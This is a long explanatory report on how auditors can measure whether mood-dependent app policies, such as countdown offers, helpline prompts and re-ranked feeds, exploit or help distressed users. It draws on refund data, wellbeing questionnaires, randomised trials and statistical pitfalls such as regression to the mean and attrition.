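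### Cooling-off rights and obstacles to cancelling

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people who buy goods online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to provide an easily visible withdrawal function. The United States has no such general right for online purchases. Its federal cooling-off rule mainly covers sales at people's homes and at temporary premises such as hotel rooms.

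Even in Europe, the right excludes concert tickets for a fixed date, and people who buy downloads can lose it by agreeing to immediate delivery. The experiments on impatience suggested that sad people may be especially drawn to things they can have at once. If so, refund records may be least useful for the products sad people want most. For other purchases, the deadline may pass while a person still feels too low to ask for a refund.

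A cooling-off right also leaves the sale in place unless the buyer acts. An operator could reverse this default by asking late-night buyers to confirm their orders in the morning and cancelling any that are not confirmed. Some buyers would forget to confirm an order they still wanted, and the auditor would have to count their regrets too.

Some operators make it harder for customers to get out of a purchase. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. According to the FTC, Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, and it took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

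Under the settlement, some people who had signed up through the disputed pages and barely used Prime received money without having to file a claim. An auditor could similarly look for subscriptions that customers pay for but hardly use. Low use doesn't prove regret, since people also keep insurance they hope never to need, but an auditor can measure it even when customers lack the energy to complain.

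In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds to settle similar allegations. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic made its cancellation and refund features hard to find, ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. A player who could lose everything they had bought would have good reason not to dispute the charge for one unwanted costume.

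Neither case was about users' moods, but both show why an auditor should not treat a low refund rate as a success. Suppose the app improves its recommendations, and the share of distressed buyers who regret their purchase falls from 45% to 30%. It also simplifies its refund page, and the share of those regretful buyers who claim a refund rises from 15% to 40%. The refund rate among distressed buyers would then rise from 6.75% to 12%. Penalising the operator for this increase would give it a reason to make refunds harder to claim again.

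### Serial returners and lost evenings

Some people return things they never regretted buying. A shopper who is unsure of her size may order two dresses and plan from the start to send one back. If $c$ is the share of regretful buyers who claim and $k$ is the share of other purchases that people return, the refund rate $F$ is

$$F=rc+(1-r)k.$$

A few serial returners can make $k$ large enough to hide the effect of regret. Mozilla had a similar problem when two volunteers filed 231 and 109 reports, while the next most active filed 65, so it left the two out of its analysis. An auditor can limit serial returners' influence by counting customers who returned something rather than returned items. But the auditor should examine serial returners before excluding them, because someone who buys five things on every bad night and returns them all the next morning may be one of the users the policy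 affects most.

Someone who spends two hours watching gloomy videos has nothing to return for a refund, and her watch time is poor evidence that she was satisfied. De Toni and colleagues found that users had watched the videos they flagged about as fully as those they did not flag. In Mozilla's study, the reported videos had been gaining a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for other videos that volunteers had watched shortly beforehand. Some viewers delete the app or set a time limit, but these actions take effort, so data on them has the same bias as refund data.

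The auditor therefore has to ask viewers about regret, ideally by letting them mark the parts of an evening they would rather have spent differently. The marginal calculation also works for minutes. Suppose people watch the mood-dependent feed for 50 minutes an evening and regret 20 of them, but watch the mood-blind feed for 35 minutes and regret 8. If the policy doesn't change how they feel about the minutes they would have watched anyway, they regret 12 of the 15 extra minutes.

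### Using surveys and refunds together

Refund records cover every buyer, including those who ignored the survey, so the auditor can use them to check whether respondents differ from other buyers. If 9% of respondents asked for a refund but only 4% of non-respondents did, the survey may overstate regret, or respondents may simply be more diligent about paperwork. Calling a few non-respondents would help the auditor tell which explanation is right.

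The survey can also show how many regretful buyers never claim a refund. Suppose 400 distressed buyers answer, 180 regret their purchase, and 27 of those have asked for a refund. The regret rate is then 45%, and the claiming rate is 15%. The survey alone puts regret between 40% and 50%. Dividing the 6.75% refund rate by the claiming rate also gives 45%, but this estimate is less precise because there are so few claims. The true claiming rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%, which would put regret between about a third and two-thirds. The claiming rate is more useful for judging the refund process itself, particularly if distressed buyers say they gave up on the kind of claim that calm buyers managed to complete.

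A more informative test makes refunds almost effortless for a random half of the buyers under each policy. The day after the blanket arrives, they get a message with a one-tap refund button and an offer to collect the parcel. If this raises the claiming rate to 80%, then for every 1,000 sessions, the mood-dependent version will produce about 22 refunds and the mood-blind one 8. The difference of about 14 is close to the 17 extra regrets, and these buyers have given up the blanket to get their money back, which is more than a survey requires of them. The message may make some buyers doubt their purchase, but it will do so under both policies, and the auditor can ask the other half about regret without sending it.

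| Regret | Refunds | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | People buy things they don't want but can return them | Costs that remain, such as overdraft charges |
| High | Low | Claiming is too hard, too late or not allowed | Refunds with the one-tap button |
| Low | High | Wrong sizes, faulty goods or serial returners | Reasons for returns, and how many people make them |
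| Low | Low | Buyers are content, or do not know what they missed | Regret after they learn of the alternatives |

When regret and refunds are low, the operator may have a good policy, or it may be selling people something they could have had for free. To find out, the auditor can tell a random sample of people who paid £6 for the breathing exercise that the app also had a free one, then ask whether they would still have bought the paid one. If many now want their money back, they had not complained earlier because they did not know about the free exercise.

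## How can an audit measure wellbeing days or weeks later?

The blanket buyer regretted her purchase on Sunday, although the blanket comforted her on most evenings for a month. A survey about regret would record her opinion on Sunday but not that comfort. An auditor who wants to judge the app by how its users feel over time has to measure their wellbeing separately. The main difficulty is that many people who feel terrible today will feel better in two weeks, whatever an app shows them.

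### Mood reports, questionnaires and records

The quickest method is to prompt people on their phones to rate how they feel right now, as Figueroa and colleagues did with a 1-to-9 scale in their trial of text messages. This relies little on memory, and people will usually answer a few prompts a day for a week or two. But a single answer may be affected more by an unrelated event, such as missing a bus, than by the app.

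Questionnaires cover a longer period. The WHO-5 asks how much of the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found daily life interesting. Each of the five answers scores from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100. According to the World Health Organization (2024), a score below 50 may indicate poor wellbeing and a need for further assessment. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change.

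The PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire, measures how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered a person over the same two weeks. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients in the 6 Months*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospital, cites a correlation of −0.73 between WHO-5 and PHQ-9 scores, so the questionnaires overlap considerably but are not interchangeable. It also reports that the WHO-5 detects 93% of people with depression and correctly rules it out in 83% of those without it. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them depressed, the WHO-5 would flag 93 depressed people and 153 others. An auditor can therefore use it to compare groups, but should not treat a low score as a diagnosis.

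An audit can collect some evidence without asking users any questions. An app can count how often someone opens it during her usual sleeping hours, and a bank can see whether she went overdrawn.

| Measure | What it captures | Period covered | How often an auditor can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone mood report | Present feeling | The moment, or the last few hours | A few times a day, for a week or two |
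| WHO-5 | Positive wellbeing | Two weeks | Weekly if necessary, but fortnightly avoids overlap |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | Two weeks | Fortnightly or less often |
| Use during sleeping hours | Being awake and on this app | Each night | Continuously |
| Overdrafts | Shortage of money | Each day or month | Continuously, with the user's permission |

The recall periods matter because an auditor can easily ask too early. If a user fills in the WHO-5 four days after buying the blanket, ten of the fourteen days she describes came before the purchase. Researchers sometimes ask weekly, as in the therapy trial that *Transdiagnostic group CBT vs. standard group CBT for depression, social anxiety disorder* describes, but consecutive answers then overlap by a week.

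### The improvement that would have happened anyway

Suppose a user's WHO-5 score varies around an average of 50, with a correlation of 0.6 between one fortnight's score and the next. After she scores 30, the app starts showing her a new breathing exercise that nobody has tested. Even if the exercise does nothing, her next score will on average be

$$50+0.6\,(30-50)=38.$$

A score of 30 usually reflects both a low spell that will partly last and some bad luck, such as a cold or a quarrel, that probably won't recur. People measured at an unusually low point therefore tend to score nearer their average next time, which is called regression to the mean. An operator that compared her two scores would credit the exercise with all 8 points, including any she would have gained without it.

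The exercise would appear to work better the longer she used it. If each score depends only on the one before, her expected score rises to 42.8 after a second fortnight and 45.7 after a third. The false benefit is also largest for people who start lowest. A user who first scored 20 would gain 12 points on average, enough to count as clinically relevant.

The same arithmetic applies when an operator selects the low scorers from a large group, using the whole group's average and the correlation across people between their scores on two occasions. In the study of hospital employees, the stability of the WHO-5 across three occasions was 0.715. That figure is for an average of the three scores and implies a correlation of roughly 0.46 between any two. At that correlation, people who scored 30 in a group averaging 50 would gain about 11 points without help.

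*Understanding Components of Therapeutic Alliance and Well-Being* followed users of a digital mental-health service who had scored 28 or less on the WHO-5, and counted a later score above 28 as recovery. Regression to the mean can produce many such recoveries. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.6 between measurements, about 57% of those users would score above 28 at the next measurement without treatment. Some of the service's recoveries may be real, but this design can't show how many.

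*Improving Well-being With a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* (Naor, Frenkel and Winsberg, 2022) contains the kind of claim that an auditor should expect from operators. The study covered 2,909 users of Kai.ai, a chatbot that offers breathing exercises and journaling prompts. Their median WHO-5 score was 40 when they joined and 52 when they last answered. The three researchers, who all worked for the company, concluded from this that such interventions are effective.

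The study had no control group, and regression to the mean could explain the whole 12 points if these users' long-run average was 70 and the correlation was 0.6. It could also do so if the average was 57 and the correlation had dropped to 0.3 by the last measurement, which for some users came more than a year later. Users who sent more messages improved more, and the model predicted almost no improvement for someone who sent none. This is some evidence that the chatbot helped, but people chose how much to write, and those already recovering may have had more energy for it.

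A randomised control removes the error. The operator takes everyone who scores 30 and shows the breathing exercise to a random half. If the half not shown the exercise averages 38 next time and the other half averages 41, the exercise accounts for 3 points of the increase, not the full 11.

Chance can still leave one group slightly worse off at the start. Suppose the exercise group begins at 29 and the control group at 31, and the exercise does nothing. Their next scores will average 37.4 and 38.6, so comparing final scores makes the exercise look harmful by 1.2 points. Comparing gains makes it look helpful by 0.8 points, because the lower group has further to rise. The auditor should compare final scores after adjusting for each person's first score, which gives the correct effect, zero.

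### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest randomised experiments on social media and later wellbeing paid people to stay off a platform altogether, a much bigger change than altering a recommendation. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), some users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. In a sample of 1,637 people, deactivation improved an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Those who deactivated saw more of family and friends, watched more television alone, and valued Facebook less afterwards.

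*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so everyone knew they were in a study about deactivation. Expectations are therefore less likely to have produced the difference between the groups. Meta's researchers took part, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

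At the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The effect on happiness among Facebook users was equivalent to about one person in twenty moving up a step on the scale, such as from "sometimes" to "often".

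These effects are credible but small, and they don't show what Facebook does to people in distress. In the 2018 experiment, deactivation helped people more if they had felt worse to begin with, but the later experiments found no significant difference in effect between people who started above and below the median. The below-median group is half of all users, so that comparison could miss a large effect on the few who are really struggling.

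Participants also moved most of the time they freed up to other apps. Leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, and people who left Instagram moved all of their Instagram time to other apps. The experiments therefore mostly compare using one app with using others. A fall in use of the audited app at three in the morning is also weak evidence of better sleep, because the user may be awake on another app.

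### How many distressed users one slot needs

An auditor comparing two versions of the app needs about

$$n=\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

users in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Adjusting for an earlier score multiplies this by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores. With $r=0.6$, the auditor needs 36% fewer people. The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points on the WHO-5.

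| Effect to detect | Size (SD) | Users per version | With an earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 WHO-5 points for everyone | 0.5 | 63 | 40 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.06 | 4,400 | 2,800 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 | 9,300 | 6,000 |
| One slot, with a tenth of the 2020 Facebook effect | 0.006 | 436,000 | 279,000 |

The last row is a guess, since a single offer could do more damage than many minutes of scrolling. The app's experiment gives a better basis for an estimate. Showing more countdown offers led to 20 marginal purchases per 1,000 distressed sessions, if the offers put nobody off. Suppose each session belongs to a different user, and each marginal purchase lowers the buyer's WHO-5 score by 10 points, a serious harm. The average loss across all 1,000 users is then 0.2 points, or 0.01 standard deviations. To detect that,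 the auditor would need about 100,000 distressed users per version, even with an earlier score for each.

If 60% of users answer the later questionnaire, the number rises to 167,000 per version. If one user in ten becomes distressed during the trial, the operator has to enrol more than 3 million people. The biggest platforms could do this, but a small shop or a university team could not.

The auditor needs fewer users if the two groups differ more in their purchases. Randomising the items themselves produces 6.7 extra purchases for every 100 users instead of 2, so about 9,000 users per item are enough. Collecting several mood reports from each person also helps. If two reports from the same person have a correlation of 0.4, the average of ten has only 46% of the variance of a single report, so the auditor needs fewer than half as many people. However, all ten reports have to come after the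 offer and before its effect wears off.

A smaller trial can still rule out large effects. With 2,000 users per version, the 95% confidence interval extends about one point either side of the estimate. A result near zero would show that the policy doesn't lower everybody's wellbeing by several points. It wouldn't rule out a loss of 10 points each for 20 users in every 1,000, so the auditor also needs to count marginal purchases and ask about regret.

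### Predicting next month from tomorrow

Waiting six weeks for every result is slow, so operators often use a short-term measure as a stand-in for a long-term one. Statisticians call it a surrogate. Let $Z$ be the version of the app, $S$ the user's mood rating the next day and $Y$ her WHO-5 score six weeks later. The condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 requires that

$$E[Y\mid S,Z]=E[Y\mid S].$$

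The app must affect a user's wellbeing at six weeks only through her mood the next day, so once the auditor knows that mood, knowing which version of the app she used must not improve the prediction of her later score.

Countdown offers could easily violate this condition. Suppose earlier records show that each extra point of next-day mood goes with 2 extra points on the WHO-5 six weeks later. The offers raise next-day mood by 0.1 points, so the operator predicts a gain of 0.2. But they also push some buyers into their overdrafts, which lowers the average WHO-5 score at six weeks by 0.5 points without affecting next-day mood, so the true effect is a loss of 0.3. Including overdrafts as a second short-term measure would correct the prediction, provided the debt has appeared by then.

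A strong correlation between $S$ and $Y$ isn't enough, even without such a bypass. Someone with a secure job may be in a better mood both tomorrow and next month, but improving an unemployed user's mood tomorrow won't get her a job. Allcott and colleagues compared their experimental results with what standard non-experimental methods would have found in the same data. The non-experimental estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when the methods followed the same people over time.

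The best way to check whether next-day mood can stand in for later wellbeing is to look at a set of past randomised trials in which the operator recorded both. If changes that raised next-day mood also raised later wellbeing by the predicted amount, the operator has some reason to rely on next-day mood when judging similar changes. A stand-in that worked for different kinds of music may still fail for loans. The relief that Rick and colleagues measured within minutes of shopping has not passed such a test, so an operator cannot use it to show that its customers are better off a month later.

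### When the worst affected stop answering

Suppose the mood-blind version of the app leaves 1,000 distressed users with an average wellbeing score of 40. The mood-dependent version leaves 950 users with the same average but sends the other 50 into serious debt, and those 50 average 10. The true averages are 40 and 38.5. If the 50 users in debt delete the app and ignore the questionnaire, the audit will measure an average of 40 for both versions and miss the harm.

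The deactivation experiments had a mild form of this problem. About 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample did not complete the final survey, and the people paid to stay away for longer were about two percentage points more likely to complete it. Allcott and colleagues checked the results with Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus respondents from the group that answered more often. Removing the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest in another gives a range for the effect. For the Facebook index, the whole range was above zero.

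This supports their finding, but Lee bounds estimate the effect only on people who would have answered under either condition. In the app, they would leave out the users whom the policy drove away. An auditor can include those users by calculating the average with their lowest and highest possible scores. If the missing 50 could have scored anything from 0 to 100, the mood-dependent average lies between 38 and 43, so the policy's effect is between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3. The range is wide, but it contains the true loss of 1.5, which the simple comparison missed.

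Narrowing it requires some information about people who stop answering. The auditor can phone a random sample of them, as with buyers who ignore a regret survey, or use overdraft records if users gave permission at the start. A higher drop-out rate under one version is itself a warning. Counting only the people who keep answering, as Naor and colleagues did by requiring at least two questionnaires, leaves out how everyone else fared.

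### Asking distressed people without exploiting the answers

An operator can learn much more about somebody's mood from a wellbeing questionnaire than from a deleted selfie. If the audit's answers reach a recommender trained on sales, it could learn which scores come before a purchase. Kai.ai recruited 85% of the users in its study from social networks, through advertisements inviting them to test how happy they were. They filled in the WHO-5 questionnaire, were free to continue with the chatbot, and then received daily routines based on their answers. The service was free and meant to help, but a shop could use the same steps to find unhappy customers.

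An outside auditor should therefore hold the participants' answers and give the operator only averages for large groups. The operator needs to tell the auditor which version each participant used, but not their names. The auditor should collect even less from bank records. To compare overdrafts, the auditor only needs the bank or the participant to report whether the participant went overdrawn that month, not every payment.

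The questions can burden the people who answer them. The last item on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, so an auditor who uses it must have somebody ready to respond. The WHO-5 is gentler because it contains only positive statements. According to the therapy trial's protocol, leaving out distress also makes it very sensitive as an outcome measure. It may be too general for an audit of sales, though, and adding a question about money worries could reveal harm sooner.

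Few people need to answer every question every week, so the auditor can send daily prompts to a random fifth of participants and ask the others only for a WHO-5 score before the trial and again after two and six weeks. Comparing the two groups would also show whether frequent questions affect mood. *Web-Based Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Well-being*, a randomised trial, gave participants a full week to complete each of its eight assessments, which is easier on them than a prompt that expires after five minutes. Participants should be able to pause the questions without losing payment.

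### The watch histories of 10,000 adolescents

A current project may link, on a much larger scale, what young people see on TikTok with how they feel. Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok’s Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health*, from February 2026, describes a collaboration between Munmun De Choudhury at Georgia Tech, Amy Orben at Cambridge and Homa Hosseinmardi at the University of California, Los Angeles. Orben collected TikTok data from more than 10,000 young people in the United Kingdom, who obtained their records under data-protection law and agreed to share them. The Huo Family Foundation is providing $1.7 million over four years.

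The records include watch histories, so the researchers can study people who scroll without posting. These histories could show whether someone watches more gloomy videos late at night, or whether their feed stays gloomy after they stop lingering on such videos. The histories may have gaps, as Amnesty International's partners found in the TikTok records they checked. The researchers also plan to simulate feeds with AI, using a method similar to the one in Hosseinmardi's YouTube audit.

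The announcement describes plans and gives no findings. Jamie and colleagues in Hosseinmardi's laboratory have published the audit of 30 new TikTok accounts, but it did not use the adolescents' histories.

With 10,000 participants, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.028 between some kind of video and wellbeing. Finding out what caused it would be much harder. They would need wellbeing scores from the same young people at known dates. The WHO-5 would be a practical measure, since it is suitable from the age of nine according to CORC's *The World Health Organisation Five Well Being Index (WHO-5)*. Even then, a teenager whose parents are separating may watch sad videos in March and feel worse in April because of the separation. To learn whether the videos themselves made her feel worse, somebody has to randomly assign real, consenting users to different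 feeds and ask them some weeks later how they are.

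## Do support resources and calmer content help the people who get them?

If the imaginary app replaced countdown offers with a helpline number or a quiet video for people who have just deleted a photo at midnight, the operator would probably lose sales, so exploitation would be unlikely. But the new policy could still do nothing for these users or make them feel worse, so an auditor should test it the same way as the offers, by comparing how people fare with and without it.

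### Getting people to use a helpline

When users search for or post about suicide, many social platforms automatically show them a crisis line number. Researchers have mostly studied how to get more people to use it.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) compared two versions of Koko, an app whose users help one another rethink stressful situations. Each of 39,450 new users was randomly assigned one version. Software, with human moderators for doubtful cases, later flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a risk of serious harm. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. One version also asked how likely they were to use the list, and invited reluctant users to pick their worries from a menu and read a short reply. For example, users who feared that the helpline would send the police were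 told that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Some hours later, the app asked the flagged users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of flagged users answered. If everyone who didn't answer had tried none of the services, the shares would be 20.5% and 16.1%. That would be one more person using a service for every 23 who got the messages, instead of one for every 11.

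The result also depends on self-report. Of the respondents who had told the app it had flagged them by mistake, 41% still said they had tried a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these people were in crisis and had denied it. Others may have answered yes after merely opening a link. People who read replies to more of their worries were no more likely to use a service, so the replies may have had little effect. Asking people how likely they were to seek help could have prompted some of them to seek it.

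*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a similar idea at 113 Suicide Prevention, a Dutch helpline. The researchers recruited visitors who had completed the helpline's online self-test, had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to get in touch. Everyone gave a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems were not serious enough. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a former help-seeker, and half read the usual general advice. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message and 35.7% of those who read the general advice followed the link to the helpline. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of getting in touch later, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the helpline is anonymous,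 so the researchers could not check whether they did.

Recorded clicks are better evidence than people's memories of clicking, so the Dutch trial casts doubt on tailored messages. It also suggests a simpler improvement, which is to offer two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", on the last screen. About a third of these reluctant visitors chose the helpline in the trial, whereas normally fewer than 10% of the people who take the self-test go on to the page about contacting it. However, people who volunteer for a study may be more open to help than most, and the trial didn't randomise the button, though an operator could easily do so.

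*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result for people whom social platforms had flagged and referred to Koko. One group received the number for 988, the American crisis line, and the other received a one-minute online intervention. In the second group, 78% said they had used the resources they received, compared with 39% in the first. The question covered whatever each group had received, so this doesn't necessarily mean that twice as many people called a crisis line. Hopelessness also fell by 0.35 standard deviations more in the second group within ten minutes (95% interval 0.03 to 0.67). Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, co-authored both Koko trials.

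Everyone in both Koko trials got some form of help, so the trials can show which prompt works better but not how much a helpline number helps by itself.

### From using help to feeling better

A support resource can lead people to use more care without reducing their suffering, so an auditor who counts only appointments may wrongly judge it a success. *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*, from the University of Washington, describes a large trial in which American veterans who had called a crisis line received supportive letters for a year. The letters led them to use more mental-health care but did not reduce suicide attempts.

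When someone searches the blogging platform Tumblr for any of more than 1,300 terms, including slang and deliberate misspellings used to get round filters, an overlay appears with links to crisis lines. Koko's chatbot also messages the user directly and, after a short exchange, can offer a free course of five to eight minutes. One course helps people plan an enjoyable activity, another offers alternatives to self-harm, and a third teaches them to reinterpret a stressful event. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, counted 6,179 completions in about a year. Hopelessness fell by 0.81 and 0.88 on a standardised scale in the two courses where it was measured, and people who took the self-harm course had a stronger desire to stop harming themselves afterwards.

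These numbers look enormous beside the effects in most trials, partly because they use a different unit. Dobias and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of the changes, whereas most trials divide by the spread of the scores. If each person's scores before and after had a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, then

$$0.81\times\sqrt{2(1-0.8)}\approx0.51,$$

so a change of 0.81 would be about half an ordinary standard deviation. That would still be large if the course caused it, but the study had no control group. It compared people's answers minutes apart, and only among those who finished, who made up between about a quarter and just over half of those who started each course. Someone who feels worse halfway through a course on self-harm and closes it does not appear in the averages.

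The evidence is better for the longer versions. Dobias and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a 20-to-30-minute version of the activity course reduced depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive therapy programme. That makes it plausible that a short course can do lasting good. A separate trial would have to test whether a quarter of the material is enough for someone who was looking for something else on Tumblr.

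Support from a person may help more than a course or a list of helpline numbers. In April 2026, Manon Morgiève and colleagues published the protocol of a French trial, *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*. The trial will compare young people who receive support from professionals through social media with others who receive only a set of resources.

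### Warnings before upsetting content

Platforms also cover some posts with a warning so that people can prepare themselves or look away. A 2023 meta-analysis by the psychologists Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet pooled earlier experiments to test whether warnings have these effects. Warnings made people feel worse while they waited for the material and did not make it less upsetting. They also did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and under some conditions made people more likely to look.

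Kelly and Sharot's "feel better" and "feel worse" labels, by contrast, did change what people read. One possible reason is that the labels appeared beside a list of search results, so readers could easily pick something else. A warning over a single video arouses curiosity and lets viewers choose only whether to watch it. An operator that wants credit for its warnings should therefore show how many people skip the covered video and what they watch instead.

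### Re-ranking a feed for someone in crisis

Instead of adding a prompt, an operator can change the feed. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a formula called RankAid, which re-sorts the items that an ordinary recommender has selected:

$$\text{score}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}-a\,v\cdot\text{risk}+b\,v\cdot\text{rescue}\big).$$

Relevance is the ordinary recommender's estimate of how likely the user is to respond to the item. Risk is how harmful the item could be to someone in crisis, and rescue is how much it could comfort or calm them. The user's vulnerability, $v$, ranges from 0 when they are stable to 1 in an extreme crisis. The operator chooses the weights $a$ and $b$, and can heavily penalize risky items without boosting soothing ones.

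The table applies the formula to two films, with both weights set to 0.2. The relevance figures are invented, but the risk and rescue figures are averages for the films that the paper classes as harmful and therapeutic.

| | Relevance | Risk | Rescue | Score when $v=0$ | Score when $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky film | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gentle film | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

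The gentle film overtakes the risky one only when $v$ passes 0.9. With these weights, no item can gain or lose more than 0.2, so a risky film that starts more than 0.4 ahead of a gentle one will stay ahead even in the worst crisis. An operator that must never show certain items to people in crisis needs to block them outright.

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tried the formula on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They asked a language model to act as a clinical psychologist and score 3,882 films for risk and rescue, based on their titles, genres and synopses. *Toy Story* got 0.05 for risk and 0.85 for rescue. When the researchers raised $v$ from 0 to 1, harmful films fell from 9.2% of users' top ten recommendations to none, and therapeutic ones rose from 53% to 97%.

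The fall in exposure shows that the formula does what its designers intended, but it is almost no evidence that RankAid helps anyone. The same labels determined which films moved down and which counted as harmful, so exposure was bound to fall. Nobody watched the new recommendations or measured anyone's mood. A synopsis is also a poor guide to how a film will affect a particular viewer. The model was instructed to treat hopelessness and severe trauma as signs of risk, but a widower might find more comfort in a bleak film about grief than in *Toy Story*.

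Ranking accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150 on a measure of how near the top a system puts the films that users rated highly. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call this loss slight and acceptable, though it is almost a third. Whether the loss matters depends on the same missing evidence. The ratings came from people in unknown moods, so a film that someone once gave five stars may be wrong for them tonight, or may be what they need.

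### The same formula with profit in it

Now replace "rescue" with the operator's expected profit, scaled from 0 to 1, and drop the penalty for risk:

$$\text{score}=\text{relevance}+b\,v\cdot\text{profit}.$$

Suppose a countdown offer has a relevance of 0.50 and a profit of 0.90, while an ordinary item has a relevance of 0.60 and a profit of 0.10. A calm user sees the ordinary item first. When $v=1$ and $b=0.2$, the offer scores 0.68 and the ordinary item 0.62, so a distressed user sees the offer first. The formula has the same structure as RankAid's and requires the same sensitive information about the user.

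An auditor who reads the code therefore has to find out where the numbers in the "rescue" column come from. An operator could start with honest labels and later let its sales team revise them, or train the labelling model on data about which calming items people buy. If the £6 breathing exercise has a higher rescue score than an equally good free one, the scores probably partly reflect profit. The auditor should also check which other teams can read $v$.

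### Recommenders that learn from mood

RankAid relies on somebody's judgement of what is comforting. A system could instead learn this by showing items and observing how users' moods change. Jain and colleagues tried this on simulated users, with a recommender that combines rewards for engagement and emotional recovery. After three days of negative or neutral emotion, it switches to a policy that earns a bonus whenever the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. They report that users spent 2.14 days in negative states, compared with 5.22 under a recommender optimized for engagement alone. But in their test of the separate rewards, users of the same system spent about 15 days in negative states, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

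The system's goal is also suspect because it infers emotions from engagement. It labels a user "happy" if she interacts a lot and watches consistently, and "disappointed" if she uses the app little and passively. Its bonus for turning disappointed users into happy ones therefore amounts to a bonus for getting them to use the app more. An operator could report excellent emotional recovery while keeping miserable people online all night. The emotion model's reported accuracy of about 98% measures only how well it reproduces these labels.

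Real mood ratings would avoid this problem, provided the system allowed for regression to the mean by comparing several items at equally low moments.

Asking people what they want is easier than measuring what helps them. Verma, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Empathic Responding for Digital Interpersonal Emotion Regulation via Content Recommendation*, asked 20 Australian adults three times a day for a week how they felt and what kind of content they would like. The options included empathic content, distraction, avoidance, relaxation and chances to express themselves. People preferred empathic content for four of the six emotions studied, and preferred it more often when the emotion was moderate or strong (78%) than when it was weak (43%).

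Verma and colleagues treat this as evidence that their recommender helps people regulate their emotions. However, they asked people what they preferred and did not compare their moods after different kinds of content. They also trained the recommender on upvotes from the discussion site Reddit, which indicate approval rather than relief. The study is useful mainly as a warning to operators who assume that a sad person wants cheering up. A trial of the imaginary app could offer empathic posts and light comedy as separate options and collect a mood rating some hours after each.

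### When most alarms are false

Every response that depends on distress requires the system to detect it, and Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that some other tool has already done so. Suppose that 2% of an app's users are in distress. A detector catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users:

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
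|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, or about one in four, are right. The detector makes few mistakes about any one calm person, but there are so many calm people that their false alarms outnumber the correct ones. In general, for a share $\pi$ in distress,

$$P(\text{distressed}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}}{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

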